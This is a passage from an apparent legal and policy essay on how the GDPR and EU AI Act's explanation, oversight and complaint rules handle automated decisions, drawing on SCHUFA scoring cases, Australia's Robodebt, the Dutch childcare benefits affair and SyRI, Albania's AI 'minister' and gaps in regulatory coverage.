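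Two months later, a regional court in Bavaria gave the most detailed answer. In LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), a woman had applied to one bank after another for loans of about €2,500 to €3,000, and all had refused. The court ordered SCHUFA to tell her, for each of 19 enquiries, what score it had sent, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each item. The court thought this would be more useful to her than a formula because it would show her what to avoid in future. It did not believe that competitors could rebuild SCHUFA's system from such answers. It also awarded her €3,000 for her feeling of powerlessness.

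The same court refused to declare SCHUFA's automated scoring unlawful in general, because it could judge only a particular score sent to a particular bank.

Other German courts disagreed about when the right arises. OLG Bamberg, a higher court, held in *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026) that Article 22 applies only if the automated decision takes direct legal effect without someone else intervening on their own responsibility. A month earlier, the Wiesbaden court that had referred OQ's case to the CJEU had ruled the other way. According to the chamber of commerce IHK Saarland, it found one of SCHUFA's explanations too abstract and ordered the regional data protection authority to intervene. Under the Federal Court of Justice's October 2026 rulings, the right still depends on whether the score was decisive in the particular case.

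Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), ruled similarly. In April 2021, a man asked a credit agency how it had scored him. A mail-order company had looked up his score in 2019, and a lower court found that a bad score could lead such a company to refuse payment by instalments automatically. In June 2026, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof overturned the judgment in his favour because the lower court had not established that anyone had refused him anything, which left him with no enforceable right to an answer five years after his request. Under this case law, a person who only wants to know how a scoring system works cannot use Article 15(1)(h) to find out.

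### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's own AI system scores loan applicants and recommends refusing anyone below 560 points. One applicant scores 540, and a loan officer refuses the loan. If the officers almost always follow the system, the refusal is probably a solely automated decision, so the bank must explain it under the GDPR. If the bank explains the refusal as the Bayreuth court ordered, the applicant might learn that she would have scored 575 if she had not missed one phone bill.

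If the officer really weighed the score against other evidence, the applicant can get a copy of her data under the GDPR, but not an explanation of the system's logic. From December 2027, Article 86 should fill this gap by requiring the bank to tell her that the system recommended a refusal, what freedom the officer had and how the officer used it.

| What the applicant might ask | GDPR, if the system in effect decided | AI Act, Article 86 |
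|---|---|---|
| Which of my data counted? | Yes | Probably, though the text does not mention input data |
| What would have changed the result? | Usually | Possibly, as one of the main elements |
| What did the loan officer contribute? | Not clearly | Yes |
| How many other people did the bank refuse? | No | No |
| How often do officers depart from the score? | No | Not expressly |
| Who chose the limit of 560, and why? | No | No |

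A city council worried about lending in its poorer districts would mainly want the answers in the bottom half of the table. Lowering the limit to 540 would help more people own homes and businesses, but would also lead to more unpaid debts. Somebody at the bank decided how to balance these effects, or left the decision to another system. The applicant can learn from the explanation how she fell short of the limit, but not why the bank uses that limit.

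How often officers overrule the system is the answer a determined applicant has the best chance of getting. If the bank says its officers are free to overrule the system, this describes the system's role accurately only if they sometimes do. A lawyer could therefore argue that an honest account of the role has to include how often they do so. The wording of Article 86 leaves room for this argument, but a court could answer that the article concerns one decision and that the applicant has learned what happened in hers.

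Explanations of this kind also mainly help applicants adapt to the scoring system. The Bayreuth court saw it as an advantage that the woman would learn which behaviour to avoid, and it is one for someone who needs a loan. But if thousands of tenants learn that moving house lowers their scores and decide to stay where they are, they have changed how they live to suit a scoring system that stays the same.

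Article 86 may add little for consumer loans, even after 2027. The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive gives borrowers a separate right to an explanation when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically, and Article 86 applies only where neither that right nor the GDPR's does. It will probably add more at the benefits agency, where no consumer credit law applies and caseworkers' involvement may keep decisions outside the GDPR right.

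### Whether individual answers add up to public knowledge

A defender of the current rules could argue that many individual explanations eventually produce the public understanding that Kulveit and co-authors call for, and that organisations behave better when they expect to have to explain their decisions. BEUC thinks this scrutiny discourages companies from using unfair criteria that would otherwise stay hidden. Under the CJEU's ruling, complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, so a bank also has a reason to avoid buying a system that nobody can explain and to employ someone who understands the one it has.

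That last effect would be valuable for collective control, but it may fade, because neither article requires a person to write the explanation. A bank could have a language model draft every letter, and the letters might be clear and correct even as fewer and fewer of its employees could have written them.

People can also combine their answers. Nothing in Article 15 or Article 86 forbids applicants to show theirs to a union or a consumer group. The Bayreuth format suits this well because it gives a number for each item. If 500 people shared such answers, and removing a missed payment typically raised the score by 35 points while removing a recent move raised it by 8, a consumer group would have a fair idea of what lowers a score. In 2018 the German organisations AlgorithmWatch and Open Knowledge Foundation tried something similar in their OpenSCHUFA project, asking people to request their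 SCHUFA records and donate copies. Journalists who analysed more than 2,000 of these found people whom SCHUFA rated as risky although their records contained nothing negative.

Courts and regulators can also spread what one person has learned. Anyone can read in the Bayreuth judgment that SCHUFA counts how often people have moved, and that it judges people by their neighbourhood only when a mail-order company asks about someone it does not know. Legislators can act on such facts. A German bill would ban all use of address data in scoring, though Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, opposes the ban. Twelve days after the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers about what the ruling meant for credit scoring. noyb (2025), an Austrian data protection organisation, has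 published a redacted decision which found that a company broke the law by not telling a man whether and how it had made an automated decision about him.

Pooled explanations can therefore be informative, but they give a distorted picture because only some people can ask for them. Suppose the bank's system recommends refusing 300 applicants, and loan officers overrule it and lend to 60 of them. The other 240 can demand explanations, but the 60 cannot, because they were neither refused nor harmed. If all 240 gave their letters to a consumer group, every letter would describe an officer who followed the system. The group might conclude that officers always do, although they overruled it in a fifth of the 300 cases. Nor could the group calculate the share of applicants from each district whom the bank refused, because it would know nothing about the people who were accepted.

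Secrecy also limits how far people can pool the explanations they receive. A company can send the most informative material to a judge and ask the judge not to disclose it, and the judge has to decide each request separately. Banks may format their answers differently, and a software update can make old answers useless for understanding the current system. The largest obstacle, though, may be the effort involved. The woman in Bayreuth won her explanation but still had to pay three-quarters of the costs of the case, because the court rejected most of her other demands. CK needed a regulator and several courts to find out why she could not have a phone contract, and few people will go to that much trouble over €10 a month.

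AlgoSoc expects that people may seldom use Article 86, and values it mainly as a last resort. Meaningful figures on its use cannot exist before December 2027. The GDPR does not oblige organisations to publish how many requests they receive under Article 15, so the public cannot easily find out how many people a bank gives explanations to each year. Neither law requires organisations to publish the explanations. The bank in the example could use data it already holds to produce a yearly table of its refusals by district and its officers' departures from the score, and a council or parliament would learn more from that table than from all 240 letters.

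## Whether individual challenges change the system

A person who is refused benefits can use a good explanation of the decision to challenge it. If she wins, the agency pays her. Other claimants gain only if somebody recognises that her case reveals a general fault, tells the people who run the system, and can make them correct it. Any of these steps can fail, and many people never complain.

### Why most complaints never begin

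Smuha describes three obstacles to relying on individuals to enforce the law, one of which she calls the knowledge gap. People often don't know that an AI system has harmed them, because they can't see how it works or even that an organisation uses it. If a benefits agency's system wrongly reduces a claimant's award by €60 a month, her letter looks much like a correct one. Even if she suspects an error, she has to prove that the system caused it.

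Another obstacle is that each person's loss may be too small to justify a legal case, which Smuha calls the threshold problem. Suppose the system underpays 100,000 claimants by €30 each in one year. The agency keeps €3 million it owes them, but no claimant has a financial reason to spend more than €30 to recover her share.

Smuha's remaining obstacle, the egocentrism problem, is that people agree to a practice because they gain something from it. A borrower may consent to an automated decision because it takes two minutes and a loan officer would take a week. Consenting appears to waive a protection, which also makes it harder for anyone else to invoke it on the borrower's behalf. "Egocentrism" is a harsh term for the choice of someone who needs money this week. But if most borrowers consent, the bank can do without most of its loan officers, and people who wanted to keep them have no say.

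*Toward empowering AI governance with redress mechanisms* (Pi and Proctor, 2025) divides the work of making a complaint into starting the process, finding the right body to complain to, collecting evidence, and receiving and responding to the decision. These steps take time, money and expertise, which the people most exposed to harmful systems often lack.

### Robodebt: hundreds of wins that changed nothing

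Robodebt was an Australian government scheme for recovering alleged overpayments of social security. It began as a pilot in 2015, went online in September 2016 and ended in June 2020. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, later investigated it.

Under the scheme, the welfare department took a person's income from tax records, averaged it over the fortnights it covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then stopped working and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gave her an income of A$500 in every fortnight, so she seemed to have hidden A$500 each time she truthfully reported earning nothing. If she couldn't disprove this, the department demanded money back, often with a 10% "recovery fee".

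Before Robodebt, compliance officers checked the most suspicious discrepancies by hand and often asked the person or their employer for more information. According to *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (Carney, 2026), the officers calculated about 20,000 debts a year, while the automated scheme could raise as many in a week. The scheme cannot have kept up that pace, because it raised 794,000 debts in total, against 526,000 people. The officers' working hours had limited how many people the government could pursue, and automation removed that limit.

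Anyone with a debt could eventually take it to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, an independent body that could replace the department's decision with its own. In March 2017, Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, set aside a debt because averaged income could not prove that the person had been overpaid, and held that the method was unlawful. He had asked the department to address specific legal questions, but its written submissions did not consider whether averaging was lawful, and it did not attend the hearing.

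The department accepted the result in that case and carried on with the scheme. Emilios Kyrou, the judge who later led the tribunal, explains how in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* (2024), a speech based on the Royal Commission's findings. The tribunal heard first-tier cases in private and did not publish the decisions. An appeal by the department would have moved a case to the second tier, which usually published its decisions. Between 2016 and 2022, the first tier questioned the legal basis of averaging in 431 decisions and accepted it in about 114. The department appealed none of the 431. According to one recommendation against appealing, made in May 2018, an appeal would put averaging "squarely into the public arena".

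In later cases, the department also did not tell the tribunal about Carney's ruling, and the department's own head never learned of the adverse decisions. Each applicant therefore had to win the same argument again. Carney counts only about 210 adverse rulings, perhaps because he counts decisions that rejected the scheme itself, while Kyrou also counts decisions that found only that the evidence was inadequate. By either count, at most several hundred people won their cases, and the scheme continued.

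Carney calculates that only about one faulty debt in 2,000 reached the tribunal, though Kyrou's figures would put it nearer one in 1,500. The department required people to go through internal reviews before applying to the tribunal, and it often avoided making the formal decision that would have given them the right to apply.

A court case finally ended the scheme. According to a summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's report, the government announced in November 2019 that it would no longer raise debts based solely on averaged income. On 27 November the Federal Court found a debt of this kind unlawful in *Amato v Commonwealth*. In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. The repayments and write-offs came to A$1.751 billion, and in June 2026 the court approved another A$475 million in compensation.

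The Royal Commission made 57 recommendations. It said the tribunal should publish its important social security decisions, officials should bring such decisions to the head of the department, and independent experts should be able to examine the algorithms. It also said the government should consider giving a public body the power to audit automated decisions. Parliament replaced the tribunal in 2024. The new tribunal must publish decisions with wide implications and can compel a department to attend hearings. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou would like to think that the tribunal would have acted by March 2017 if it had had these powers.

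Carney thinks the reforms do more to correct individual errors than systemic ones. The tribunal can report a pattern only if enough people bring it their cases, and the reforms do little to increase that number. In December 2024, the tribunal's president referred a systemic problem for the first time. It concerned how the department had assigned people's earnings to fortnights. The council responsible for inquiring into such problems declined to investigate, but the department suspended recovery of the affected debts fairly promptly.

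People may also find it hard to learn how the next scheme works. Australia's *Government Response to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* accepted 56 recommendations, at least in principle. According to Carney, it rejected the recommendation to end the automatic secrecy of cabinet documents, so ministers could keep important details of a future scheme in those documents. From 10 December 2026, Australian privacy law will require organisations to disclose that they use computer programs for significant decisions about people, but not to explain how the programs work.

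### The Dutch childcare benefits affair: years of lost appeals

Australian claimants often won in the tribunal, whereas many Dutch parents lost in court. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and later demanded money back from many of them. DutchNews.nl's *Full-scale parliamentary inquiry into child benefits scandal* (2021) reports that the authority labelled at least 10,000 people as fraudsters, in some cases over tiny mistakes on forms. Some of them lost their jobs, homes or marriages.

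The authority used a risk-scoring model to choose some of the applications it checked, but much of the harm came from a rule that officials applied after a check. If a parent could not account for part of the childcare costs, she had to repay the whole year's allowance. For example, a parent who had received €10,000 but could not prove she had paid her own €500 contribution might have to repay the full €10,000. A human overseer who followed the rule would have reached the same result as a machine.

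Parents appealed, but for years the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for such disputes, agreed with the tax authority that the law required full repayment. It abandoned this interpretation only in October 2019. Its rulings were public and carried great authority, unlike the tribunal decisions in Robodebt. These qualities can help a court's correction spread, but here they helped to keep the harsh practice in place because officials and lower courts could rely on the rulings.

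The court also knew little about what happened after its rulings. Bart Jan van Ettekoven, who chaired its judicial division, told a parliamentary committee that for a long time it had not known that the repayments were ruining families. NL Times' *Dutch gov't severely criticized in parliamentary hearings on benefits scandal* (2023) reports that the tax authority had always said it would agree to payment plans, but it later emerged that it had not followed the guidelines on what people could afford. Judges who see one file at a time depend heavily on an agency's own account of how it usually behaves.

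Political action eventually brought the accountability that the appeals had not. A parliamentary committee heard witnesses under oath and published its report, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), on 17 December 2020. According to DutchNews.nl's *‘Unparalleled wrong’ was done to parents accused of childcare fraud* (2020), the report found that ministers, civil servants, parliament and even judges had played a part in the injustice. The government resigned the following month. A further inquiry examined the wider policy on fraud and produced the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024).

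Repairing the damage has also been difficult. NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026) reports that the finance ministry compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims. At €30,000 each, those payments would total €600 million. After so many years, a government has to choose between examining every case, which keeps real victims waiting, and paying people quickly, which is expensive and sometimes compensates the wrong people.

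### SyRI: organisations against a law

While Dutch parents were still losing their appeals, a group of organisations took the state to court over another fraud detection system. SyRI, short for Systeem Risico Indicatie, combined government data, such as work, tax, housing and benefits records, to select people for investigation. It gave points for each sign of possible fraud and flagged people whose score passed a threshold. The government did not routinely tell people that it had flagged them.

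Such a flag is difficult to challenge as an individual decision. In Australia it generally would not count as a reviewable decision, and Carney thinks it should not become one, because it harms people no more than an investigator's choice of which file to open. Carney wants regulators to check these systems for bias instead. In the Dutch case, a civil court checked the system. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) shows how the claimants got the court to do so.

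Two of the claimants were individuals, both authors and columnists. The court refused to hear their claims because they had not shown that SyRI might have processed data about them. It was not enough that the government could, in principle, use almost anyone's data. The knowledge gap thus became a procedural barrier, because the two had to show a connection with a system that worked largely in secret.

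Four organisations could sue over SyRI without naming anyone it had flagged, because Dutch law allows an organisation to bring a case to protect the interests it exists to promote. One of the four, Privacy First, represents all citizens of the Netherlands. A trade union federation joined in support. But the court turned away the organisation closest to the people SyRI might investigate, a national council that represents users of the benefits system, because it was only a consultative body without legal personality.

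The organisations asked the court to set aside the legislation behind SyRI. On 5 February 2020, the court ruled that the legislation violated the right to respect for private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights. It agreed with the government that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that the state should use new technology to do it. But the legislation did not disclose what counted as a sign of fraud or how the model worked, and no independent body had to review a project as a whole before it started. The government said it had validated the model, but neither the public nor the court could check this.

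Analysts at a government inspectorate checked SyRI's results for false positives before the ministry sent a report about anyone. The court did not consider this sufficient, partly because the public could not see how the analysts made their final selection. It therefore examined whether outsiders could check the whole procedure, including the analysts' review, a broader question than whether a person reviewed the results.

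The ruling formally removed the legislation's binding force only for the four organisations and the people whose interests they represent, though Privacy First's constituency makes that a very large group. The court refused to order the government to publish the risk models used in two projects or to destroy the data it had collected. It also left public bodies their general power to share data to fight fraud. The court objected to the legislation "in its current form", so parliament could try again with a more transparent version.

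### What separated the outcomes

| | Robodebt tribunal cases | Dutch childcare appeals | SyRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who brought the case | People with a debt | Parents facing repayment | Organisations |
| What they challenged | One debt | One repayment demand | The legislation behind the system |
| Were rulings published? | Not at the first tier | Yes, by the highest court | Yes |
| Effect on other people | None in practice | Confirmed the harsh rule until 2019 | The legislation stopped binding everyone the organisations represented |

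The target of the challenge made the clearest difference. In Australia, a tribunal could cancel one person's debt without deciding anything about the next. In The Hague, the organisations challenged SyRI itself, so the court had to rule on the whole system to find in their favour. The government could not end that case by correcting one person's file, because no individual file was in dispute.

The organisations' right to sue mattered mainly because SyRI was secret. People with a Robodebt knew about it because the department had sent them a demand, so an individual could bring *Amato*. The decisive difference between that judgment and the tribunal's rulings was that it came from a public court, whose reasoning the department could not treat as one member's opinion. To change the system, a published and authoritative judgment must also read the law correctly, as the Dutch appeals show.

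Three cases cannot show how much each factor contributed. The challenge to SyRI also had the advantage that officials had started only five projects since the legislation took effect, so the government could lose the system without much disruption. The government used Robodebt to meet savings targets, and officials defended it stubbornly. Carney describes a similar problem with Universal Credit, Britain's main benefit for people of working age. Its automated calculations penalised some people whose paydays fell at awkward times, but the government successfully argued that rebuilding the system would cost too much. A court victory may change less when the state depends heavily on a system, even if the judges agree that the system treats people badly.

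### How groups can act under EU law

The organisations in the SyRI case relied on Dutch rules about who may sue. EU law offers groups three other routes, with different requirements.

Article 85 of the AI Act lets any person or organisation complain to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the Act. Pi and Proctor describe it as a remedy for people when an AI system has infringed their rights under the Act. The article's wording is broader. The complainant needs only grounds to think that somebody has broken the Act, so there need not be an identified victim. A union could report that the benefits agency's overseers lack the competence that Article 26 requires, even if every claimant had received the right amount.

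Article 85 requires the authority to take complaints into account in its work, but its weakness is that it does not entitle the complainant to a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a person can go to court if a data protection authority ignores their complaint for three months. Like Article 86, Article 85 will be of little use against Annex III systems until December 2027.

Article 80 of the GDPR covers representation by non-profit organisations that work on data protection in the public interest. Under its first paragraph, such an organisation can complain or sue on a person's behalf only if that person asks it to. The second paragraph allows member states to let organisations act without a request. In a 2022 case that German consumer organisations had brought against Meta, the CJEU held that an organisation acting without a request need not name an affected person and can instead describe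 a category of identifiable people whose rights the processing may have infringed.

Where a country has chosen that option, an organisation could argue that the benefits agency decides claims solely by computer without a valid exception. This would address the threshold problem, because no claimant would have to pay for a case over €30. It would also help with the knowledge gap, because the organisation could rely on evidence about the procedure instead of one person's file. But the claim must still concern people's data protection rights, and the second paragraph does not cover compensation. An organisation that wants money for claimants needs their mandate or another legal basis.

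The EU's 2020 Representative Actions Directive lets approved bodies, mostly consumer organisations, sue businesses that break certain EU laws. Article 110 of the AI Act added the Act to those laws. To stop an unlawful practice, an organisation need only show that the practice may harm consumers' collective interests, not that any individual consumer suffered a loss. To obtain compensation, it must show which consumers the case concerns. A consumer organisation could therefore ask a court to stop a bank from using a lending system without the required oversight before anyone had identified a harmed borrower.

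However, this route only protects consumers against traders, so it generally would not help employees managed by algorithm or claimants in a dispute with a benefits agency. Robodebt, the childcare affair and SyRI all involved the state using its public powers, so the directive would probably not have helped in any of them.

All three routes can work without a named victim, at least when the aim is to stop a practice, but they all require a breach of the law. Smuha proposes adding a right, modelled on environmental law, for any member of society to challenge certain public decisions about AI.

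### The case for test cases and deterrence

A defender of individual rights can fairly reply that these rights have already produced structural results. *Amato* concerned one person's debt, and its reasoning helped to clear hundreds of thousands of other debts. The challenge to SyRI succeeded on the right to private life, which belongs to individuals. Smuha herself mentions the 2019 *Urgenda* case, in which the Dutch Supreme Court relied on human rights to uphold an order that the state cut greenhouse gas emissions. Organisations brought both Dutch cases, so individual rights may be an adequate basis for structural claims when the law lets a suitable claimant use them.

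Test cases can also be quick. Carney recalls *Green v Daniels*, a 1977 dispute about Australia's practice of denying unemployment payments to school leavers over the summer. The country's highest court ruled on it within months. Robodebt lasted more than three years after its online launch, even though Australia had by then built a system of tribunals and legal aid. This suggests that individual litigation need not be as slow as the response to Robodebt was.

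Deterrence is harder to judge, because nobody records the unlawful systems that officials decided not to build. Robodebt gives some idea of the incentives. The department eventually had to repay or write off about A$2,200 per debt on average. At that rate, losing only the 431 cases in which the tribunal questioned averaging would have cost it less than A$1 million, compared with A$1.751 billion for the scheme as a whole. The department could afford to ignore losses in individual cases but not the class action, and the total cost including compensation has reached A$2.4 billion.

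The Australian department's behaviour since then is consistent with some deterrent effect. Besides suspending the debts affected by the 2024 ruling, the government paused some automated cancellations of unemployment payments after realising they did not match the law. Carney says this second pause came very late. A change of government and intense publicity may also explain the caution just as well as the litigation does. Still, officials who have seen an unlawful scheme cost billions have a reason to seek and read legal advice.

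An individual right can change an institution, but someone has to find a suitable claimant and pay for a case that may be worth only a few thousand dollars to that person. Australia's Robodebt Royal Commission praised the public-interest work that legal aid commissions and community legal centres did during the scheme, and recommended that the government take it into account when deciding their funding. Much of the money for such test cases therefore comes from the government that would have to defend them.

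## What the rules leave uncovered

The claimants in Australia and the Netherlands could all argue that the state had broken the law. But an organisation that uses AI lawfully and competently can still leave the public with less influence over it. Governments and companies can also give AI a great deal of work that the oversight and explanation rules do not cover.

### An agency that breaks no rule

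Suppose the benefits agency has 500 caseworkers, who each work 1,600 hours a year and together decide 100,000 claims. (These figures are invented.) They spend eight hours on each claim, interviewing claimants, gathering documents and deciding. The agency then buys an AI system that does most of this work and keeps 20 experienced caseworkers as overseers. Together they work 32,000 hours a year, so each claim still gets about 19 minutes of human review.

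The overseers are well trained and can reject any recommendation, and they override 3% of them. The agency tells claimants that it uses AI, explains its decisions and lets them appeal. Its decisions are as accurate as before.

It would be hard to find a violation of the AI Act at this agency. Yet the number of people who apply its policy has fallen by 96%, and 97,000 of its 100,000 decisions match what the system proposed. The match rate is weaker evidence than it seems, because the old caseworkers might have decided most of those claims the same way. The drop in the number of people matters more for collective control.

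Of the four questions to ask of any safeguard, the agency does worst on whether it still depends on people. If a tenth of the 500 caseworkers had refused to carry out an unlawful instruction, about 10,000 claims a year would have gone undecided. A tenth of the overseers is two people, whom the agency could probably replace within weeks. The rules also don't account for the scale of the change, because they apply to each claim separately.

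The small number of overseers limits people's ability to decide differently. All 20 used to do the work themselves, but if a new parliament ordered the agency to stop using the system, they could decide only 4,000 claims a year at the old pace, or 4% of the total. Pressure to save money has not weakened the oversight so far, because the agency still pays for 19 minutes per claim.

No individual has an obvious complaint. A claimant has received the right amount, a human review and an explanation. She could argue that the overseers rely on the system so heavily that it makes the decisions, as in the SCHUFA case, but the agency could point to the 19-minute review time and the 3,000 overrides. Even if she won and the agency raised the review time to half an hour, the change would restore only 11 of the 480 lost jobs. A dismissed caseworker can claim notice and redundancy pay, but she has no right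 to keep her job on the ground that the public needs her. Voters have lost some influence over the agency, but they all share that loss, which makes it a societal harm in Smuha's sense.

The change frees 768,000 hours of work a year, and voters might prefer the government to spend the money saved on nurses. An elected parliament could reasonably accept the change for that reason. But neither the AI Act nor the GDPR requires anyone to find out how well the agency could still work without its system, so parliament may accept the change without knowing how much the agency depends on the system.

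### Laws, budgets and advice

Annex III of the AI Act covers systems that help judges interpret and apply the law, but not systems that help a ministry or parliament write it. A ministry could therefore use AI to draft new benefit conditions that change the outcome for thousands of claimants, without having to assign an overseer under Article 14. Article 86 would not apply either, because the system is not listed in Annex III and a draft law is not a decision about a particular person. Article 22 of the GDPR also concerns decisions about individuals, so it would not cover the draft.

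Budgets show why this distinction matters. Suppose the agency pays each of 100,000 claimants €6,000 a year. If its system misreads one claimant's payslip and takes €60 from her, she can appeal, and an overseer should have had the chance to catch the error. If the minister accepts a 1% cut proposed by the finance ministry's AI system, every claimant loses €60, but none of the three provisions applies.

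Advice to ministers is harder to judge, because the minister still decides. Ministers have always relied on papers other people wrote, and a good AI adviser might offer them more options than an official would. But the hiring and lending professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment also made their own decisions, and biased advice still shifted those decisions. The AI Act requires a provider to help a caseworker reviewing one claim stay aware of automation bias, but it requires nothing similar for a minister who uses AI to set the rules for all claims. The Act's duties on systemic risk fall on the companies that develop the most powerful general-purpose models, not on a ministry that uses one.

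There are good reasons to leave lawmaking out of a law about risky products. Parliaments have their own safeguards, including debates, amendments, votes and constitutional courts, and it would be odd for a market regulator to inspect how members prepare their speeches. But these safeguards work well only if someone involved understands the draft. A committee can summon the official who wrote a clause and ask why it is there, and that official can resign or speak to a journalist if the minister's answer is false. If an AI system wrote the clause and nobody studied it closely, the committee can still hold the minister responsible but may learn very little about why the clause is there.

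### Albania's AI "minister"

In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister who would oversee public procurement. He promised that decisions on tenders would pass "into the hands of Diella" and that tendering would become "100% incorruptible", according to bne IntelliNews' *Albania names world’s first AI-generated minister as Rama unveils fourth-term cabinet*. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition politicians thought the government would use the program to hide corruption.

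DW reports that the presidential decree appointing the cabinet did not list Diella as a member. It made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", so a person remained accountable for the system. But if Diella ever replaced the judgement of procurement officers in many ministries, influence once spread among them could move to the prime minister's office.

The government has since described a more modest role for Diella. The Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, an official Albanian account of a speech by Rama, states that humans will still make the decisions. Diella is to supervise the technical specifications, the calculation of budget limits and the evaluation of bids, and to draw information about companies from more than 40 public registers. Albania announced its AI minister well before it had an AI system that could do the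 job. Rama said in the speech that work on building the new system was ready to begin, and the agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj* reports that the economy minister hoped to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of the following year.

Albania is not an EU member, so the AI Act does not bind it, but its plan is a useful test of the rules. Annex III does not list public procurement, so Article 14 would not require anyone to oversee the evaluation of bids, and Article 86 would not require an explanation. Article 22 of the GDPR would not cover most bidders, because it protects individuals and most bidders are companies. EU procurement law does give losing bidders the right to reasons and a review, whether or not the authority used AI to evaluate their bids. The taxpayers who fund the contracts have no equivalent right. Even if Albania were in the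 EU, these rules would not legally bind Rama to his assurance that humans will decide.

The plan also has a serious aim, because officials who can refuse an unlawful order can also take a bribe. Keeping human discretion therefore has drawbacks, which may be large in a country with corrupt procurement. Yet Rama's own figures for the years before the new system suggest that ordinary reform can achieve a lot. In the speech, he said that procedures without a competition had fallen from 31% of the total in 2012 to 2.4% in the most recent year.

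A second Albanian project comes closer to lawmaking. The law firm McCarthy Tétrault describes plans for 83 AI assistants, each serving one member of parliament. The assistants would transcribe sessions, brief members on debates they missed, draw on knowledge of EU legislation and suggest responses during debates. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026.

None of the three provisions would cover these assistants in the uses described. Annex III does not list software for legislators, and no citizen is the subject of a decision when a member reads out a suggested reply. The assistants could strengthen parliament by helping a member with few staff to understand a long bill. They could also weaken it if many members relied on the same system to understand events and decide what to say about them. The result would depend partly on who chose the supplier and the instructions,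 and the AI Act's oversight rules govern neither choice here.

### Military and national security uses

Article 2(3) of the AI Act excludes systems placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exclusion applies to private contractors as well as armies and intelligence services. Because the purpose must be exclusive, the Act still covers a police force's later use of a military surveillance system to investigate ordinary crime. It also covers products that providers sell for both military and civilian purposes.

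The GDPR also leaves out national security activities, mainly because the EU treaties make national security the responsibility of each member state. Articles 14, 86 and 22 therefore do not guarantee that a person will remain involved in these activities. Other law still applies, including the laws of war and each country's own rules on its armed forces and intelligence services, so the exclusion does not give soldiers unlimited freedom to delegate to AI.

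This omission matters especially for structural disempowerment because AI could let rulers do without obedient soldiers. In August 1991, hardliners in Moscow tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev, but their coup collapsed within days, partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament building. Article 14 would help only a little even if it applied, since a few loyal overseers could meet its requirements. But without it, the public has one fewer legal safeguard where losing control would be most dangerous.

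### Business decisions and culture

The AI Act and the GDPR cover some of the economic decisions that matter most to individuals, such as who gets a job or a loan, but they leave out many of the decisions that determine how many jobs and loans there are. For example, Annex III of the AI Act covers a system that chooses among applicants for a post, but not one that advises the company to abolish the post before anyone applies.

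The rules also leave out most dealings between firms. Suppose a supermarket's AI system compares suppliers every night and drops a dairy cooperative. Two hundred farmers lose their main customer. Article 22 protects none of them, because the decision concerned a contract between two companies, and the system is not on the high-risk list. Competition between suppliers did similar damage long before AI, but a human buyer might have known the farmers, listened to a complaint from the town's mayor or worried about the supermarket's reputation.

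*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why such choices matter when added together. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of the United States' gross domestic product (GDP), and the share of GDP that pays for labour has stayed around 60% for over a century. People could lose influence as workers and customers and still become richer, through shares or government payments. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. It would be hard to detect under a law that relies on identifying harmed individuals, because many people's living standards would be rising.

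The rules cover culture mainly where it affects elections. Annex III of the AI Act lists systems intended to influence how people vote, but not systems that recommend songs, choose news stories or write novels. The Act also requires publishers to label AI-generated text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Here too, a company could comply while replacing most of its human workers. A newspaper could have AI do most of its reporters' work and print the results unlabelled, as long as an editor checked them and took responsibility.

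The table marks an activity as "reached" if the provision normally applies to it and "partly reached" if it applies only under further conditions. Article 6(3) exempts systems that are only minor aids from the AI Act's requirements, even if they are listed.

| Area | Activity | AI Act, Article 14 (oversight) | AI Act, Article 86 (explanation) | GDPR, Article 22 (automated decisions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
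| Economy | Hiring, managing workers and lending to individuals | Reached | Reached | Partly reached |
| Economy | Abolishing jobs before anyone applies, investing and choosing suppliers | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| State | Benefits and asylum decisions | Reached | Reached | Partly reached |
| State | Drafting laws, setting budgets and advising ministers | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| State | Military and national security uses | Missed | Missed | Missed |
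| Culture | Influencing how people vote | Reached | Partly reached | Partly reached |
| Culture | Recommending and producing news and entertainment | Missed | Missed | Missed, with rare exceptions |

The invented benefits agency belongs in the row for benefits and asylum, where coverage is among the best. "Reached" means only that a rule applies, and the agency example shows that a rule can apply without keeping the public in control.

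### Many lawful systems at once

The Swedish National Board of Trade's *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), written by Heidi Lund, deals with the cultural part of this gap. Lund examines lawful consumer products that rank, recommend and nudge. For example, someone who pauses on videos about weight loss may soon see more extreme ones and less medical advice. No single video has to break a rule or cause measurable harm, because the effect comes from repetition across millions of people over several years.

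Lund sorts the risks by whether they affect the information people receive, how they interpret it or what they do. EU law addresses all three poorly because it generally requires an unlawful act, a defective product or an injured individual. The EU also has no authority with a clear mandate to manage long-term effects on society. Market surveillance authorities deal with products, and platform regulators deal with online services.

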